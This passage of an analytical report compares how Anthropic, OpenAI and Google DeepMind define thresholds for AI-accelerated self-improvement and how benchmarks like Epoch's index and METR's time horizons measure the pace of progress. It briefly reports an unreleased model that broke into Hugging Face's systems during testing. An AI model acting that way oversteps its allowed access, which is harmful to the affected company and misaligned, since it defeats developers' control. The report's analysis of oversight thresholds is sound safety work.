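The table leaves out the separate factor of 3 for estimates that already include post-training gains, except in the fifth row, which shows the effect of keeping it. In the last column, 2 again means exactly twice the normal pace.

| Source of the changed input | Calculation | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Years of ordinary progress in a 1,000-fold rise |
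|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, no change | 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 | 35 | 1,245 | 1.9 |
| Language models since 2020 | 5 × 2.8 × 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 1.8 |
| Chip sales since 2024 | 2.5 × 2.8 × 3 | 21 | 441 | 2.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 4.2 × 2.1 × 3 | 26 | 700 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, post-training added | 4.2 × 6 × 3 | 76 | 5,700 | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, post-training included | 4.2 × 6 | 25 | 635 | 2.1 |
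| Epoch AI, all software progress | 4.2 × 10 | 42 | 1,764 | 1.8 |
| MIRI, median | 4.2 × 16 | 67 | 4,500 | 1.6 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 4.2 × 60 | 252 | 63,500 | 1.2 |

Apart from the catch-up rows and the row that counts post-training twice, the thresholds range from 441 to 1,764, and a 1,000-fold rise means progress at 1.8 to 2.3 times the ordinary pace. Anthropic's informal 35-fold rate fits these estimates better than one would expect from its derivation. This is partly luck, because its low figure for efficiency and its separate allowance for post-training come to about the same total as newer estimates that cover both together.

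The table uses each newer figure as a better measurement of the old reference rate. But the newer figures also draw on more recent data, so a higher one could mean that progress has sped up. For example, the models MIRI studied came out after most of those behind the 2.8 figure. Epoch AI's reviewer is unsure how fast software improved before the recent growth in post-training, and thinks progress may have accelerated since.

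If so, the old threshold of 1,245 still applies, and the newer figures describe the present pace. If computation grows 5-fold a year and software progress is 10-fold, the combined growth is 50-fold, which is only 1.1 times the reference pace on a logarithmic scale. Even 60-fold software progress, which is almost certainly too high for the frontier, would give 300-fold a year, or 1.6 times the reference pace. None of these central estimates reaches twice the reference pace.

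### How much faster software has to improve

As in Anthropic's 81-fold example, software progress must more than double if computation keeps growing at its old rate.

Let C be the ordinary yearly growth in computation and S the ordinary yearly growth from software. In Anthropic's figures C is 4.2 and S is 2.8 × 3, or 8.4. Two years of progress in one year means growth of (C × S)². If computation still grows by C, software has to grow by

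(C × S)² / C = C × S² = 4.2 × 8.4² ≈ 296

The speed-up is the ratio of the logarithms:

log(296) / log(8.4) ≈ 2.7

Software therefore has to advance by 2.7 years of ordinary progress in one year. In general, the speed-up is 2 + log(C)/log(S), which is more than two whenever computation grows. The table gives the result for other rates of computation growth during the test year, with the threshold held at 1,245.

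| Growth in computation that year | Growth needed from software | Software speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 249-fold | 2.6 |
| 4.2-fold | 296-fold | 2.7 |
| 2.6-fold | 478-fold | 2.9 |
| 2-fold | 622-fold | 3.0 |
| None | 1,245-fold | 3.3 |

The lower rates are plausible. Epoch AI found that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, and that runs could stop getting longer after 2027. If they did and nothing replaced that source of growth, growth in training computation would fall from 4.2-fold a year to about 2.6-fold.

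The required speed-up depends relatively little on the uncertain estimates of software progress. The 80 per cent interval in the Epoch newsletter runs from 2-fold to 50-fold growth a year. If software ordinarily grew 2-fold a year, its progress would have to be 4.1 times as fast, which corresponds to a threshold of about 71. If it grew 50-fold, its progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast, which corresponds to a threshold of about 44,000.

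All of this assumes that software and computation advance independently, which the work of Gundlach and colleagues gives reason to doubt. In their example, efficiency measured against the LSTM grows 63 per cent a year while computation grows about 4-fold. If the same relationship held and computation grew only 2-fold, efficiency would grow about 27 per cent. A shortage of chips would then slow software progress too, and AI researchers would have to make up both losses with new methods. The 3.0 in the table is therefore probably too low if chips are scarce.

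### Fixed and moving reference periods

Anthropic's reference period has fixed dates. The alternative is a moving period, such as the six years before each assessment. The usual argument for fixed dates is that they keep the standard from rising as progress speeds up.

The argument is strong, as a simple case shows. Suppose AI tools make progress 20 per cent faster each year than the year before. In the fourth year, the pace exceeds double that of a fixed reference period. But it never reaches double the average of the previous six years, because that average is rising too, and the ratio settles at about 1.8. After ten years, progress is six times as fast as it was originally and still hasn't crossed the threshold. A threshold based on a moving period can detect a sudden jump, but it could miss gradual automation indefinitely.

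The argument for a moving period is that the pace can change for reasons unrelated to automation, and a threshold based on old dates doesn't distinguish those changes from the effects of AI doing research. For Anthropic's unit, chips alone are unlikely to cause a false alarm, because if software improved at its ordinary rate, training computation would have to grow 148-fold in a year to reach the threshold.

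A new method discovered by human researchers is a more realistic cause. Epoch AI's review estimates a roughly 10-fold gain from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If that was the whole post-training gain for the year they arrived, effective compute grew about 118-fold, or 1.3 times the reference pace. If it came on top of the usual 3-fold gain, growth was 1.6 times the reference pace. Neither is a false alarm, but in the second case AI systems would only have had to raise the pace by another fifth to reach double the reference pace.

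A moving period would handle this change badly in the other direction, by treating an exceptional surge as normal. Models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as before on Epoch's benchmark index, so a threshold of twice the pace since 2024 would be nearly four times the earlier pace. Some of that growth was also temporary. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding their training for reasoning at that rate for only one or two more years.

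When growth in computation slows, a moving reference period works better than fixed dates, though it takes six years to adjust fully. Once the whole period reflects computation growth of 2-fold a year, the ordinary yearly rate is 2 × 8.4, or about 17, and the threshold falls to 282. Software progress then has to be 2.3 times as fast as usual to reach the threshold, compared with 3.0 times under fixed dates, so a shortage of chips is less likely to hide a large speed-up in research.

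Fixed dates are better for a threshold meant to warn that safety work may fall behind. They miss some automation when chips are scarce, but in that case overall progress has not doubled and developers have more time to prepare. A moving period can miss a sixfold acceleration. Even with fixed dates, revised estimates can change the number. A developer that replaced 2.8 with 6 and kept its separate factor for post-training would raise its threshold more than fourfold without changing the definition. To prevent that, it would have to publish its inputs and explain any revision, or keep the 1,000-fold figure regardless of later research.

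### Whether outsiders can run the test

Outsiders cannot run Anthropic's test as written because it requires figures that developers mostly do not publish. Epoch AI counts only models whose training computation it can estimate. Its first entry above 10^26 operations was Grok 3, in February 2025, and it projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Grok 4 held the record for training computation for a year, which could mean that developers had stopped building larger models or that they had stopped disclosing enough for anyone to tell. Public data on post-training computation are even scarcer, and Epoch AI's reviewer considers them too limited to support a reliable growth rate.

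Estimates for whole companies are easier to make. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. These estimates could reveal a slowdown in the supply of computing power, but a company's total does not show how much went into its best model.

Effective compute can be roughly estimated without the missing figures. In Ho and colleagues' equation, a rise in capability of ΔC is equivalent to multiplying training computation by e^(ΔC/k), however much computation the developer actually used. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on their scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. With their average k, GPT-5 had about 28 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5, despite probably using less actual computation. Using the k from Llama 2 instead gives 16 times, and the k from Llama 3.1 gives about 100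 times. With a range this wide, an outsider could not say with any confidence whether a model had crossed a 1,000-fold threshold.

It is easier to tell whether the pace has doubled, because k cancels out. The yearly growth of effective compute on a logarithmic scale is ΔC/k, where ΔC is the yearly rise in capability. If k has stayed the same, this growth doubles exactly when ΔC doubles, which an outsider can check from benchmark results alone.

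That condition may not hold. The transformer gained more from each increase in computation than the LSTM did, and a later change of method could have the same effect. To check k for 2026 models, researchers would need a developer to train a family of them at several sizes with the same methods and disclose the computation used for each. The newest such family that Ho and colleagues could use, Llama 3.1, dates from July 2024.

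## OpenAI's 2024 model generation and Google DeepMind's historical rates

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI bases its acceleration threshold on how long a generational improvement takes, such as the step from o1 to o3, two of its models that reason through a problem at length before answering. A model meets the threshold if it causes such an improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", for example in four weeks, and sustains this speed for "several months". Applying the threshold requires no estimate of training computation or software progress.

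OpenAI calls this test the lagging indicator for its Critical level of AI self-improvement. Either this or the leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", is enough to reach that level. OpenAI treats both as signs that a model can improve itself recursively, which it equates with fully automated AI research and development.

Either indicator could easily be met without the other. A company might have an agent better than any human scientist but still wait months for its experiments to run because it was short of chips. Thousands of agents at the level of ordinary engineers might also bring a company to fivefold speed while people still chose what to study. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. That statement is about automation, so it doesn't show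 how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

The High level, one step below Critical, also refers to 2024, but it compares researchers instead of models. To reach it, a model must help each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would, relative to the researchers' 2024 baseline. Like Anthropic's fixed dates, the fixed year keeps the standard from rising as tools improve. But the baseline already includes some help from AI, because OpenAI's researchers had AI tools in 2024. For biological weapons, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021.

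Giving every researcher an assistant does not imply any particular pace of progress. If competition for the same chips meant that a team's output rose with the square root of its labour, doubling the labour would make progress only 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI describes High as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety work that Critical would require. But the only safeguard it requires at High for self-improvement is security controls that meet its High standard. In cybersecurity, High also requires safeguards against misuse and, for large internal deployments, against misalignment.

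*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary, calls the High threshold "not too high" because models below it "aren't scary in this category". OpenAI assessed o3 as below High when the model came out.

### How long the o1-to-o3 generation took

If four weeks is a fifth of a generation, the generation took 20 weeks. The release dates give several possible lengths, because OpenAI introduced both models in stages. It released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. It previewed o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025, the day after the date on the framework.

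| Start and end of the generation | Length | A fifth of that length | Speed-up if a generation takes four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview to o3 preview | 14 weeks | 20 days | 3.5 |
| Full o1 to o3 release | 19 weeks | 26 days | 4.7 |
| o1-preview to o3 release | 31 weeks | 43 days | 7.7 |
| Full o1 to o3 preview | 2 weeks | 3 days | 0.5 |

The gap between the two full releases is closest to OpenAI's example and is probably the one it had in mind, but that gap ended in April 2025, and the definition refers to progress in 2024. Of the gaps between comparable stages, only the one between the two previews falls entirely within 2024, and it gives a limit of 20 days. If OpenAI produced a step of this size every five weeks, its pace would be 2.8 times that of 2024 measured by the gap between previews, 3.8 times measured by the gap between full releases, and 6.2 times measured by the longest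 gap.

The two-week gap shows how much announcement dates depend on decisions about publicity, though nobody would use it as a reference. Safety decisions now affect these dates too. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow releases. If OpenAI dated progress by release, a delay for safety would look like slower research. A four-week generation followed by a two-week pause would take six weeks, and the measured speed-up would fall from 5 to 3.3.

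OpenAI could avoid this by recording when a model first reaches a given level of ability inside the company, but outsiders would then depend on OpenAI for the dates.

The word "generational" is no more precise, because OpenAI does not define how large an improvement must be to count as a generation. The reference to 2024 does rule out the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as the comparison. That step took nearly three years, and a fifth of that is about seven months.

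### The rule as a yearly rate

Measuring the size of the step avoids some of these problems. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model across many benchmarks, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1. A gain of 4.4 points every four weeks comes to

4.4 × 52/4 ≈ 57 points a year.

From o1 to o3, OpenAI's models gained 4.4 points in 20 weeks, or about 11 points a year. The best models have recently gained 14 to 15 points a year, a pace at which the same step takes about 16 weeks. OpenAI's example therefore requires about four times the recent pace, not five.

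The other possible lengths for the generation give different rates.

| Length of the 2024 generation | Reference rate, points a year | Five times that rate | Multiple of the recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weeks | 16 | 81 | 5.4 to 5.8 |
| 19 weeks | 12 | 61 | 4.1 to 4.4 |
| 20 weeks (OpenAI's example) | 11 | 57 | 3.8 to 4.1 |
| 31 weeks | 7 | 37 | 2.5 to 2.6 |

The 19-week row is the most consistent because it pairs the finished models' scores with their own release dates. If o1-preview was weaker than the full o1, the gain from o1-preview to the released o3 was larger than 4.4 points, and the rate in the last row is too low.

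Basing the reference rate on two models also makes it sensitive to errors in their scores. If the true gap were 3.4 points instead of 4.4, the annual rate in the four-week example would be 44 points, and if the gap were 5.4, it would be 70. An average over many models would depend much less on the error in any one score.

### How much progress comes before the line

Six months at five times the 2024 pace produces two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, it produces 15 months of progress. In OpenAI's unit, a new generation every four weeks for six months gives six and a half steps, each the size of the one from o1 to o3. Together they add about 29 points on the index, or about two years of progress at the recent pace.

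*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, puts the figure at about three years. It takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that progress speeds up from its normal pace to five times that pace, then stops accelerating. Six months at the full pace would produce two and a half years of progress. A steady two-month speed-up beforehand would account for the other half-year, since the pace would average three times normal. A year-long speed-up would add three years instead, for a total of five and a half. Three years is therefore a cautious estimate if "several" means six, but a two-month speed-up followed by only three months at the full pace would produce 21 months of progress.

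Waiting to confirm a speed-up could use up all the time available for preparing defences. In the earlier example, a company needs twelve months to prepare for a capability it expects in eighteen. At fivefold speed, the capability would arrive in 3.6 months. If the company waited six months for confirmation, it would already have the capability, and its defences would be far from ready.

There is a reasonable case for waiting before a step as drastic as halting development, since one quick release could be luck or the result of research that began years before. But OpenAI could take less drastic measures after a shorter period of rapid progress.

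A steady pace just below the threshold is a bigger problem. If OpenAI's models improved four times as fast as in 2024, each generation would take five weeks, and the lagging indicator would never apply, even though each year would bring four years of progress at the 2024 rate. The leading indicator might detect this, but according to the LessWrong post, it requires a model to surpass the best human researchers first, which is too late for a warning. OpenAI designed the High level to give that warning, and it requires only better security.

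### Whether anyone can measure it

The LessWrong post also argues that nobody can measure the lagging indicator, because OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one with another, or specify how many months "several" means. OpenAI does omit all three. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that it can measure the relevant capabilities, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations". But OpenAI also describes the danger of self-improvement as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" in capabilities. A test of whether a model can do research may be mature and still not show how fast models are improving.

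The post overstates the uncertainty when it suggests that even a fivefold speed-up might fall within measurement error. It cites the first published interval for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, which spans a factor of about three. The revised interval, which spans a factor of 11, would support the point better. But both intervals describe uncertainty about the rate, not about the ratio of two rates. An assessor who measured 2024 and the present in the same way would make many of the same errors in both periods, and those errors would largely cancel in the ratio.

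Chance variation over short periods would not cancel out, because a four-week window may contain one release or none. A speed-up is easier to distinguish from this variation when it is large and when there are several months of data rather than one. OpenAI's threshold requires a high multiple and a long wait, which make it late but also less likely to produce a false alarm.

The post's complaint about who applies the test is harder to answer. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the model, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. Outside groups had tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. METR's review of Anthropic's August report suggests that outsiders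 can usefully assess claims about pace if a company gives them private data.

The post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, reaches two months. An independent body would determine when this happens. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The post assumes that the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months, which would have given developers about two years to prepare. It concedes that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.

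In the discussion below the post, one participant argued for stopping immediately. Another agreed that this would be ideal but thought a line in the future was more politically acceptable. They were discussing whether the proposed line was strict enough, and neither defended OpenAI's wording.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) dates most of the framework to December 2023. At least the present wording of the acceleration threshold must be newer, because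 o1 did not come out until 2024.

OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is less definite. In it, the company promises to "evolve" the framework to combine safeguards for training and deployment and better reflect what future models can do, but does not mention the self-improvement threshold.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November 2026. It was still using the existing levels on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released a security model rated Critical to a small group of vetted customers that day. The April 2025 wording therefore probably still applies, including the rule on halting development at Critical.

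The same rule covers cybersecurity, so OpenAI's handling of Astra gives some idea of how it would apply the rule to self-improvement. In August, the company kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements, but let training and evaluations that already met them continue. If a model crossed the self-improvement threshold, OpenAI would probably impose a similar partial and temporary stop.

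OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, does not seem to replace the threshold either. OpenAI (2026) wrote it to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The announcement lists cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control among the areas covered. Rapid self-improvement could come under loss of control, but the announcement mentions no threshold for it.

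The company's more recent proposals concern how capable models are, not how fast they improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Its logarithm is the same kind of prediction error that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic efficiency. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8.

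Pachocki wants developers to agree on scores they will not exceed until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not propose a first limit or a date. A week later, OpenAI's leaders also argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

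A limit on capability, like the time-horizon limit proposed on LessWrong, doesn't need a reference period. If progress speeds up, developers reach the limit sooner but still have to stop there. However, the right level is hard to choose in advance. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores, and he expects more abilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.7 without knowing what they will be.

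Perplexity would also be a poor measure of the generation that OpenAI chose for its acceleration threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as essentially the prediction error of a base model, before fine-tuning and other later training. OpenAI built its o-series by training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Such training could produce rapid progress without changing the base model's perplexity. Comparisons between companies may also be unreliable. Microsoft's AI chief told PYMNTS's readers, in effect, that different labs' scores are not directly comparable.

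### Google DeepMind's changing reference rate

Google DeepMind seems to have made its threshold less specific over time. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, gave the example of a model that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025, the example became a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. By September 2025, the framework referred to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, with no multiple or dates.

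The threshold changed from a threefold speed-up in methods to a twofold speed-up in overall AI progress, but the two can be nearly equivalent. With Anthropic's growth rates, tripling the pace of algorithmic efficiency alone makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast, while tripling the pace of all software progress, including post-training, makes it 2.2 times as fast.

The dates of the reference period matter because models have improved about twice as fast on Epoch's index since 2024 as before. Suppose the period begins at the start of 2020 and the slower pace held until the end of 2023. If the period ends then, the present pace is double the reference rate. If it also includes all of 2024, the reference rate is 20 per cent higher, and the present pace is only about 1.7 times as fast. Neither figure would settle whether the threshold has been met, since Google DeepMind offered the doubling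 only as an example and also required AI to have contributed to the acceleration.

The phrase "historical rates" leaves even more to the assessor's judgment. A company could compare the present with the slower years before 2024 and find an acceleration, or with the last two years and find none. The looser wording lets a company act on strong evidence without waiting for an exact multiple, but outsiders cannot tell in advance what would count as an acceleration.

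### The same thresholds in effective compute

The three thresholds can be roughly compared in one unit using Anthropic's 35-fold yearly rate. Twenty weeks of ordinary progress at that rate is about a 4-fold rise in effective compute. OpenAI's threshold would then require a 4-fold rise every four weeks, which compounds to about 85-fold in three months or 7,200-fold in six. Anthropic's threshold is a 1,000-fold rise in a year. Doubling the 2020–2024 rate would mean about a 1,760-fold rise in a year, if computation for language models grew 5-fold a year over that period and the other factors stayed at Anthropic's values.

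These totals don't show how much the length of a speed-up matters. The next table assumes that all the designs have the same ordinary pace, that Anthropic waits to observe two years of progress within one year, and that "several months" means at least three.

| Pace during the year | Progress in that year | Anthropic's line | OpenAI's lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the ordinary pace throughout | 2 years | Just met | Not met |
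| Four times the ordinary pace throughout | 4 years | Met after six months | Not met |
| Five times for two months, then ordinary | 1.7 years | Not met | Not met |
| Five times for three months, then ordinary | 2 years | Just met | Just met |
| Five times for six months, then ordinary | 3 years | Met | Met |

When progress is very fast, OpenAI's indicator can be met before two years of progress have accumulated. In both of the last two rows, it is met three months after the speed-up starts, while two years of progress take twelve months in the second-to-last row and about five in the last. But a moderate acceleration can continue indefinitely without meeting OpenAI's indicator. Anthropic's policy allows it to act on a projection, in which case it doesn't have to wait for the progress to accumulate.

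Making overall progress five times as fast would also require a large speedup in software. If computation keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, software progress has to run at 7.7 times its ordinary pace, compared with 2.7 times for a doubling of overall progress. More chips would reduce the software speedup needed, but OpenAI's wording requires the model to cause the improvement. It is unclear how much of the improvement the model must cause. This already matters in practice, because OpenAI attributes the steep acceleration in its perplexity results in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computation, and only partly to automation.

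Revised estimates of algorithmic efficiency cannot change OpenAI's reference point, because the step from o1 to o3 has already happened. But that step becomes harder to use as a comparison as models improve. Once new models answer nearly every question on the tests that separated o1 from o3, an assessor can no longer use those tests to tell whether the latest improvement is equally large, and needs harder tests and a way to put the old and new results on one scale.

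## Measuring progress by benchmark index or task length

According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) stop distinguishing between the best models within one to three years. Anthropic's reference period lasts six years, so no single benchmark could have tracked the best models throughout it, let alone up to 2026.

A scale for aggregate capabilities has to rank models from different years and also measure the distances between them. Ranking is easier. If this year's best model beats last year's on every test, it is clearly better, but that doesn't show whether this year's improvement was twice as large as last year's.

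Two common scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), of which Anthropic has its own version, and METR's time horizon, which is based on task length.

### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI borrowed its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

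1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the model should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a third model took both of their tests. Suppose an old model and an intermediate one took an easy test, and the intermediate one and a new one took a hard test. The intermediate model's two results show how much harder the second test is, which is enough to put all three models on one scale.

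Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from benchmark scores alone. It ignores release dates and training computation, so the method doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to qualify, because a score near 0 or 100 shows little except that the test was too hard or too easy. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions in July.

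The formula does not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. Epoch fixes both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025), so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

How much one index point raises a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but about 35 to do the same on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. At 15 points a year, the improvement takes about ten months on ARC-AGI and more than two years on WeirdML.

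### The frontier line and its break in 2024

To measure how fast the frontier advances, Epoch AI keeps only the models that beat every earlier score, which leaves 17 of the 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It then fits two straight lines that must meet at a break. It tests 5,000 dates for the break and chooses 8 April 2024, which gives the smallest squared errors.

The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The ratio is 1.85, which Epoch reports as a 90 per cent acceleration.

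The evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for how much or when. When Epoch resampled the data, two lines scored better than one in 80 or 90 per cent of samples, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra complexity. The 90 per cent interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

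The index can't give a rate for 2018. Its standard version starts with models from 2023, and Epoch AI relaxed its rules to extend it back to December 2021. Epoch left out 2019 and 2020 because it had only two models with enough scores from those years. The extended version covers a little over two of the six years in Anthropic's reference period, and Epoch warns that the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. A developer that uses 8 points a year as the rate for 2018–2024 assumes that progress was equally fast in the nearly four years the index doesn't cover.

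Progress was also uneven within those two years. In early 2022 the best score jumped by almost 9 points in seven weeks, when GPT-3.5 overtook a model from Microsoft and Nvidia. GPT-4 added 7 points a year later. Over the following eleven months, up to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best score rose by less than one point. If the reference period were only the year after GPT-4, almost any later year would count as a dramatic acceleration.

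In an update based on data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and to earlier models. The frontier for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The frontier for earlier models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The ratio of the two rates before rounding is about 2.2.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the best score, 174, by November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. In September, Epoch had projected a best score of about 168 for that month, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the actual score is at the upper edge of the interval.

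The comparison is not exact, because Epoch re-estimates every score when it adds models and benchmarks, but the two fixed scores, 130 and 150, provide a check. The frontier took 13.5 months to go from 130 to 150, a pace of nearly 18 points a year. It then gained 24 points in about 15 months, or 19 points a year. Measured this way, the best models were improving less than a tenth faster, despite the November jump.

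### How METR measures task length

METR hires people to do the same tasks it gives to AI models, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the models and work as fast as they can. They don't know the codebase or the background, so they probably take longer than someone who does the same work every day.

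A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If two people take one hour and four hours, the length is two hours, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. If nobody has completed a task in a timed attempt, METR estimates its length.

Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve for the probability p that the model completes a task of length t:

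p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR takes a task's difficulty from human working times, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores.

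Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) published results for its original suite of 170 tasks and for a new suite of 228.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
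| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

Since 2024, the horizon has grown 2.2 times as fast as over the full series on the new tasks, and 1.8 times as fast on the original tasks. Changing the tasks and retesting a smaller set of models was therefore enough to move the result from below a doubling to above it. On the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent.

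Both ratios understate the change, because the series since 2019 includes the fast years since 2024. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in November 2019, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had one of 3.6 minutes. That is a 90-fold rise in four years, or one doubling every 225 days. By this rough calculation, progress since 2024 has been about 2.5 times as fast as in those four years. The GPT-2 figure is unreliable, because METR never retested the model on the new tasks and the original estimate was very uncertain.

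Whether the pace of progress has doubled therefore depends on the scale. On the ECI, twice the earlier pace would be 16.7 points a year, and the pace after April 2024 was just short of that, at 15.5. On the time horizon, twice the earlier pace would be a doubling about every 112 days, and the pace for models since 2024 has been clearly faster.

### How far the horizons can be trusted

In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made all its curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones. It changes the estimated rate of progress much less than it changes the horizons of individual models. If it lowered only the newest horizon in the January table, by the full 20 per cent, the doubling time since 2024 would rise from 89 to about 92 days.

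Other reasonable choices, such as which tasks to include, change individual results more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all tasks but about 7 hours on those that METR had kept private. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap mostly reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

A model's estimated horizon can also fall when the model succeeds at more tasks, because of how the curve is fitted. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which made it cross 50 per cent at a longer task length.

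Errors that grow with task length matter more for an acceleration threshold than errors that are the same for every task. If METR overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be unchanged. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledges that systematic errors in the long tasks could distort the measured acceleration in 2025. If the newest models' horizons were half as long as measured, the doubling time since 2024 would be about 102 days instead of 89.

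The scale also reached its limit just as questions about acceleration in 2026 became pressing. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the new suite nearly saturated. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tracker's log lists no later additions, and Globaia's November chart still ended in April, at roughly 17 hours. The series therefore can't show whether the pace changed again later in 2026.

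### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

Suppose a model's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months.

| Time | Horizon | Doublings in the past year | Hours gained in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 4 hours | 2 | 3 |
| After two years | 16 hours | 2 | 12 |
| After three years | 64 hours | 2 | 48 |

When task length doubles every six months, progress is steady if measured in doublings but four times as fast each year as the year before if measured in hours. An assessor who used hours would therefore find that progress was accelerating, even though the trend had not changed.

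The ECI has the same ambiguity, though it is harder to see. Epoch could replace its scores with new ones that double for every 15 points on the present scale. The ranking of models would stay the same, and so would every predicted benchmark score once the formula was changed to match. But a steady pace of 15 points a year would become a pace that doubles every year.

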